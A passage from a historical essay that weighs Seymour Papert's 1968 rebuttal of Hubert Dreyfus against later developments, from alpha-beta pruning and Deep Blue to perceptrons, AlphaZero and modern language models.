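Dreyfus based his distinction between checkers and chess on how fast their search trees grow. Papert accepted that the chess tree grows faster, and took 30 legal moves as a plausible average for chess and 7 for checkers. With those figures, searching four turns ahead in chess means examining 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play, and searching seven turns ahead in checkers means examining 7⁷ = 823,543. A checkers program can therefore search almost twice as far ahead for the same work.

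That is a large practical advantage, but a matter of degree, since searching to the end of the game was out of reach for both games in 1968. Papert pointed out that a program can also mix the two methods, and that MacHack could examine every legal move for the first few turns and only plausible ones after that. He added that although no exact and practical method for chess was known, nobody had proved that none existed.

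Papert was less careful with his best-known piece of arithmetic. Huston Smith, a colleague who admired Dreyfus, had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of about twenty moves. Smith seems to have got this from *Alchemy*, where Dreyfus wrote "as many as twenty moves". Papert said that any of his freshmen could have shown Smith that this was absurd. With only five choices at each turn, there are 5²⁰ possibilities, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years for a single move, or about 2,500 years if there were seven choices at each turn.

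But a program can reach the same decision without examining every possibility. Suppose it has found that its first move leads to an even position at worst. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins a rook for the opponent. It can stop examining the second move, because no other reply can make that move better than the first. This is alpha-beta pruning, which Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, calls the most reliable pruning method in popular use. If the program always tries the best move first, the number of final positions it must examine falls to about twice the square root of the full number.

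| Choices per turn, 20 turns ahead | Full search | Alpha-beta, best case | Time at one position per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 trillion | 19.5 million | 3 years, cut to 20 seconds |
| 7 | 80,000 trillion | 565 million | 2,500 years, cut to 9 minutes |

Alpha-beta greatly weakens Papert's calculation, and he should have mentioned it, since Kotok's group at MIT had already used it. His conclusion still holds for the computers of the time. billwall gives MacHack's speed as about ten positions a second, far slower than the assumed one per microsecond. At that speed, even 19.5 million positions would take more than three weeks for one move. That figure is also an unrealistic best case, since alpha-beta saves nothing if a program tries the worst moves first.

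Alpha-beta doesn't help Dreyfus separate the two games either, since it also works for chess. In the best case it cuts MacHack's 127,575 lines to about 1,080, not counting the extra captures. At ten positions a second, searching them takes a little under two minutes, which fits a tournament clock that allowed each player two hours for 40 or 45 moves.

### Dreyfus's account in 1972

In the 1972 book that grew out of *Alchemy*, Dreyfus admitted that MacHack had beaten him, called himself "a rank amateur", and repeated in a note that in 1965 no program could beat an amateur. He thought that AI researchers had finally produced a competent program because his criticism had embarrassed them. Greenblatt says instead that another program's bad play provoked him.

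Dreyfus called MacHack at best a class C amateur. This was fair, since its rating at the end of 1968 was 1529, and class C runs from 1400 to 1599. But that is the class of an average tournament player, so its play was much better than what he had described in 1965. Dreyfus also had reason to complain that the other side exaggerated. Donald Michie, a leader of British AI research, had written in 1968 that machines could play chess "at championship level", which was far from true.

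Dreyfus was wrong about why MacHack had stopped improving. He wrote that it had lost all its tournament games for two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", which was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. This was plainly a prediction. Greenblatt gives a more mundane explanation in the Computer History Museum interview. After 1967 or 1968 he spent most of his time on system software and later on new computers, and only toyed with the chess program now and then. Papert had complained in the memo that Dreyfus never considered how much work a programmer had put in, and the complaint applies here too.

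### From Deep Blue to self-taught programs

Papert was not a reliable forecaster of computer chess either. By Greenblatt's account, Papert bet the international master David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, and two grandmasters lost to programs in 1989. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after the deadline Simon had set.

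Dreyfus had been right to doubt Simon's date. But Deep Blue was a digital computer that used search and hand-written rules for judging positions, so it refutes Dreyfus's claim that significant progress in chess would need a different sort of machine. It examined about 200 million positions a second, some twenty million times as many as MacHack. This bears out Papert's warning against judging all digital computers by the small ones of the first decade. Deep Blue's success doesn't show that Dreyfus was wrong about how people play, because no person searches like that. It is also weak evidence about riddles or ordinary language, since he had always granted that the rules of chess are explicit.

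In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Nobody has done this for chess, so Dreyfus was right that checkers is easier to calculate completely. But the proof took years of computing and relied heavily on pruning, which Dreyfus had thought checkers could do without. The remaining difference between the games is one of size, as Papert said.

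AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2017, is the program that comes closest to Dreyfus's picture of a human player. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 28 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because a neural network trained on its games against itself directed the search toward promising moves. In Dreyfus's terms, it could find the interesting part of the board before counting out possible moves.

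This result supports one of Dreyfus's claims and counts against another. He doubted that anyone could write down what makes a position dangerous or a move worth considering, and DeepMind's programmers didn't have to. But he had also said that a digital computer needed such definitions, and AlphaZero ran on digital computers without them.

The strongest chess programs now have ratings far above 3,000, and no person has ever reached 2,900. Programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so these aren't exactly comparable to human ratings, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

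## Dreyfus's reply and the later record

Dreyfus replied with a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). It quotes remarks Papert made at a meeting and a book Papert wrote with Minsky, but none of its notes cites the memo. The acknowledgments still list Papert among the critics without whose help the book would have come out sooner and been easier to read, "but also easier to dismiss". The thanks may well have been sincere, because Dreyfus had rewritten several passages that Papert attacked.

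The two men had clashed before the memo. In November 1966 RAND held a meeting of computer scientists, some of whom called *Alchemy* "sinister" and "hilariously funny". J. C. R. Licklider, who had proposed a partnership of people and computers in 1960, tried to defend Dreyfus's recommendation of such a partnership. Papert answered, "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good", and said that agreeing with even one of his conclusions was unprincipled. Dreyfus called such responses a "panic-reaction" and left their causes to psychologists, but this did not answer anyone's objections. He defended his own accusing tone by saying that AI papers read like debaters' briefs and that he could only answer in kind. Oettinger, the translation researcher, wrote the preface and asked AI researchers to correct Dreyfus "gently but ever so firmly".

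### Four assumptions

Dreyfus says that he is criticizing the philosophical assumptions of AI researchers and not their technical work, some of which he praises. This partly answers the charge that he was an incompetent outsider, since examining assumptions is a philosopher's job. But he also makes technical judgments in the first part of the book, where he reviews programs and concludes that two five-year phases of research failed.

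Dreyfus thought researchers stayed confident because they took four things for granted. One of these, the biological assumption, is that the brain works through some equivalent of on/off switches. Nerve cells fire all-or-nothing pulses, which look like binary digits. Dreyfus replied that the brain is digital only if each pulse stands for a definite step in a computation. If the rate of the pulses carries the information, the brain is an analogue device. Papert had complained that Dreyfus separated brains from computers by talking loosely about an infinity of facts and ignoring the physics. The new argument is better, and Dreyfus supports it with the work of the computer pioneer John von Neumann and of neurophysiologists. But it doesn't establish a limit on what digital computers can do, because they can also calculate with rates.

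The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules, consciously or not, as a computer follows a program. Papert had accused Dreyfus of relying on how thinking feels, but here Dreyfus offers a logical argument. If all intelligent behavior follows rules, a person needs a rule for applying each rule, then another for applying that one. The regress stops only if people apply some rules without further instructions, and then skilled behavior might not need unconscious rules either. This defeats the claim that people must be following rules, but leaves open whether they do. The regress is not a problem for a computer, because its circuits carry out basic instructions directly.

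Papert could have added that he was building machines, not modeling people. Dreyfus had some evidence against that defense. Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about simple neural networks (machines or programs loosely modeled on nerve cells), partly for readers who wanted to know "how the brain computes thoughts".

The epistemological assumption is that everything people understand can be expressed in formal rules, which a computer could use even if people don't. Papert had complained that Dreyfus never made "formalizable" precise. Dreyfus now ties it to Boolean functions, which are combinations of "and", "or" and "not". He also distinguishes a rule that describes a skill from a rule that someone follows. In an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, a cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright. For a given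 tilt, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a quarter of the curvature. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and nobody could work it out while riding.

The distinction helps Dreyfus answer Papert's thought experiment about the sealed computer that sorts cubes, because it allows for an exact rule that the observers cannot state. But it also helps Papert, because an engineer who knows the bicycle formula can use it in a machine whether or not cyclists use it themselves.

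The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a programmer can state without reference to any situation. It bears most directly on Papert's own theory of intelligence as knowledge. Dreyfus points out that a knife means different things in a kitchen, an operating room and a fight. To interpret the knife, a program has to recognize the context, but to do that it has to pick out the relevant objects, which seems to require a broader context. Papert's pair of equations is still a good reply, since a program could consider objects and contexts together and keep the combination that fits best. But somebody would have to get all the possible contexts into the machine, and neither man knew how.

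Dreyfus had better support for some of his practical charges. Papert had said that Dreyfus ignored computing capacity. Dreyfus replied by quoting a 1967 report in which Newell and George Ernst retired the General Problem Solver and wrote that larger memories would ease its problems, but that "conceptual difficulties would remain". Papert had also made fun of Dreyfus's worry about searching long lists. Dreyfus answered by quoting C. A. Rosen, a robotics researcher, who wrote that "new methods of organization are badly needed" for large stores of facts. A Stanford Research Institute team simulating a robot had spent 90 percent of its effort on simulating the robot's surroundings, and concluded that it was cheaper to build a real robot and let it look at the world.

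Dreyfus was less successful in bringing his survey up to date. He added a chapter on newer work, including Bobrow's algebra program, but by his own account Minsky's students had finished this work by 1964, eight years before the book appeared. Dreyfus joked that, by Bobrow's standard, a machine would understand English if it was told "You are on" and then answered "Yes" to "Are you on?" This is a fair criticism of Bobrow's use of the word "understand".

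### What Dreyfus changed

The changes between the two texts suggest that Dreyfus listened to Papert on some points. In 1965 he had contrasted Ashby's excitement about the geometry proof with the proof's "antiquity and triviality". In 1972 he changed this to "antiquity and simplicity" and no longer called the theorem the first in Euclid. He still left out Ashby's remark that the proof takes about three lines, and he still listed the theorem among the early successes of Gelernter's program.

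Dreyfus made a bigger change to his account of checkers. He had claimed that a program could explore "all possibilities" to a depth of as many as twenty moves. He changed this to "all plausible moves", which avoids Papert's arithmetical objection. He also stopped including checkers among the games that a machine can calculate without discarding branches, and cited Samuel's checkers program as a partial success among complex formal systems, the area that includes chess. He thus gave up the distinction between checkers and chess, which Papert had attacked at length. In the conclusion he still wrote that the boundary was near, but he cut the statement that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

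Dreyfus kept his charges against Simon and made some of them harsher. He now blamed the myth of the chess machine on "Public gullibility and Simon's enthusiasm". In 1965 he had written that Simon announced a program that "will play" creative endgames. In 1972 he changed this to "played", although Papert had explained that Simon's article was about people following a set of rules.

Dreyfus added a note with better evidence. Papert had counted four places where Simon mentioned that his rules depended on checks. Dreyfus replied that the article's opening summary omits any mention of forced mates, and that the article ends with a general statement about expert players. This complaint is reasonable, since many people read only the summary and the conclusion, but it doesn't support the more serious charge that Simon's group hid its failures.

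In 1972 Dreyfus still ended his quotation from Wiener just before Wiener said that the machines "go very wrong". If Dreyfus had read Papert's memo, as his other changes suggest, the omission is harder to excuse than it was in 1965.

### Neural networks

Dreyfus at first agreed with Papert about neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built networks called perceptrons, which learned to classify patterns from examples. Dreyfus cited Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as evidence that people had exaggerated the networks' prospects.

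A simple perceptron adds up evidence and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it should output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs contribute *a* and *b* when they are on, and let the threshold be *t*. Each input must be enough by itself, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the output must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. Then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

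An extra layer lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit turns on only when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but they guessed that studying them would be unproductive. In the 1980s, researchers popularized backpropagation, a training method that traces an error back through the layers and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed.

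In another note from 1972, Dreyfus allowed that a sufficiently complex neural net might be able to learn, and wrote that readers should keep the possibility in mind. He was less open to Papert's suggestion that a machine needs a child's ability to learn before anyone can expect it to perform like an adult. Borrowing from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he asked how a child knows whether a teacher who points at a table and says "brown" means its color, its shape or its name. He thought that children work it out because they share activities and interests with the teacher, and that learning therefore presupposes the abilities it was supposed to explain.

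In the 1979 edition, Dreyfus argued that common sense is mostly know-how, which adding facts cannot supply. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he credits his brother Stuart with the missing argument, an account of how people become skilled in which beginners follow rules but experts see at once what to do. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum had claimed that adults still unconsciously follow the rules for tying shoelaces. Dreyfus said this was like claiming that cyclists who learned with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

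Newell and Simon defended the rules in a way that should have bothered Papert. They said their main evidence was negative, "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how else intelligence could work. This is close to the unthinkable fallacy, except that Newell and Simon were inferring that a method was necessary because nobody could think of another. At first the only alternative the Dreyfus brothers had was that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later called "somewhat vague and implausible". Neural networks gave them a much better example, because a network learns from pairs of situations and responses without anyone writing rules to connect them.

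In a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* about AI, the Dreyfus brothers described two schools, one that studied problem solving and used logic, and another that studied learning and used statistics. They defended the second. In an essay for the same issue, "One AI or Many?", Papert admitted some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, but he still thought that people were exaggerating what the new networks could do.

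By 1992 Dreyfus considered the argument over rule-based AI finished and described his book as "a view of a bygone period of history". He also conceded that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible. The 1965 paper had called for a different kind of computer, but he now accepted that his criticism didn't apply to an ordinary computer simulating a neural network. This was a substantial retreat, but he ended the introduction by doubting that anyone could build a device enough like a human being to learn as people do.

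### The disputed abilities today

Digital computers now do much of what Dreyfus said they could not, including using ordinary language. In 1972 Dreyfus published a harder version of the toy-box story, written by the philosopher John Haugeland. Little Johnny plays beside his pen and draws with a red pen, then finds his toy box inside the pen. A program can no longer work out which kind of pen is meant just from the mention of toys. Current language models interpret both versions correctly. The original example is famous, so a model's training data may have included discussions of it, but models also interpret new sentences of the same kind correctly.

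The design of most current language models bears on the old argument about circularity. It follows the transformer, a translation program that researchers at Google described in 2017. The transformer represents each word of the original sentence as a list of numbers, then revises all the lists together, layer by layer, using information from the other words. "Box" can therefore influence "pen" while "pen" influences "box". This is close to what Papert had in mind with his two equations, except that the program learns the relations between the words from examples instead of having a programmer state them.

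Computer vision followed a similar course. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. In a competition that allowed five guesses per picture, it missed the right label 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Within three years, other networks had brought the error below 5 percent. Nobody gave these networks a list of the traits that all dogs share. People recognize many things without such a list, as Dreyfus had said, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer needed one.

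Robot table tennis fits Papert's expectations better. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. It learned much of its play in simulation. In 2025 engineers at MIT built a fast, light arm that returned about 88 percent of the balls in their tests. Its software predicted the ball's path and calculated a stroke from the physics of the arm, much as Papert had said an engineer could. The long delay suggests that he underestimated the work, but the computer's speed was not a permanent barrier.

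The record on theorems is more mixed. Dreyfus reported in 1972 that a program called SAM had helped solve an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, but he stressed that a mathematician had guided it. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open for about sixty years. The program searched using explicit rules, so progress was possible without learning. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Simon's forecast of an important new theorem came true long after his deadline of 1967.

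The best case for Dreyfus is that he identified the part of the research program that would fail. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense, and programs for language and vision improved dramatically when researchers let them learn instead. In a table in his 1972 book, Dreyfus wrote that people learn such nonformal activities from "perspicuous examples", meaning especially clear ones, but he entered "None" for the kind of program that could perform them.

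That entry is a large part of the case for Papert. He defended the possibility that digital computers could do these things, and they now do. He was also right that small programs were poor evidence. The billion bits of memory he cited as an economic barrier now looks small. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bits, which is 2,800 times Papert's figure.

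Papert expected programmers to supply most of a machine's knowledge, and he dismissed the self-organizing machines of the "romantic" cyberneticists. Neural networks organize themselves during training, at least in the sense that nobody chooses their billions of settings. His defenders can answer that the early enthusiasts expected too much from small random networks, and that people still had to design the training and collect the data. Both points are true, but he was still wrong about where most of the knowledge would come from.

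Language models, which have no bodies, pose a similar problem for Dreyfus's 1972 argument that a machine able to use natural language would need a body in order to be at home in the world. His defenders can say that the models borrow from the writing of people who have bodies, or that they don't really understand what they write. The first reply may explain how the models succeed, but anyone who gives it concedes that they do. The second changes the question from what computers could do, which Dreyfus had asked, to whether they are conscious.

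### The episode as an example

People now cite the episode in support of opposite views. Stager and Martinez side with Papert. Dreyfus directed his 1965 arguments at programs with hand-written rules, so they give little support to warnings about today's AI. For the same reason, Papert's replies don't show that every objection to neural networks is mistaken.

On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Stuart Armstrong used *Alchemy* in 2013 as a case study in prediction. He considered Dreyfus an outsider with no particular expertise in AI, and found the accuracy of his criticisms more impressive for that reason. Armstrong credited him with correctly predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade.

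How much credit Dreyfus deserves depends on which of his claims one considers. In 1972 he wrote that human abilities were unprogrammable "using presently conceivable techniques", which holds up well as a judgment of the rule-based methods of his day. But Papert was answering a stronger claim from one of Dreyfus's 1967 articles, that intelligent behavior "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer".
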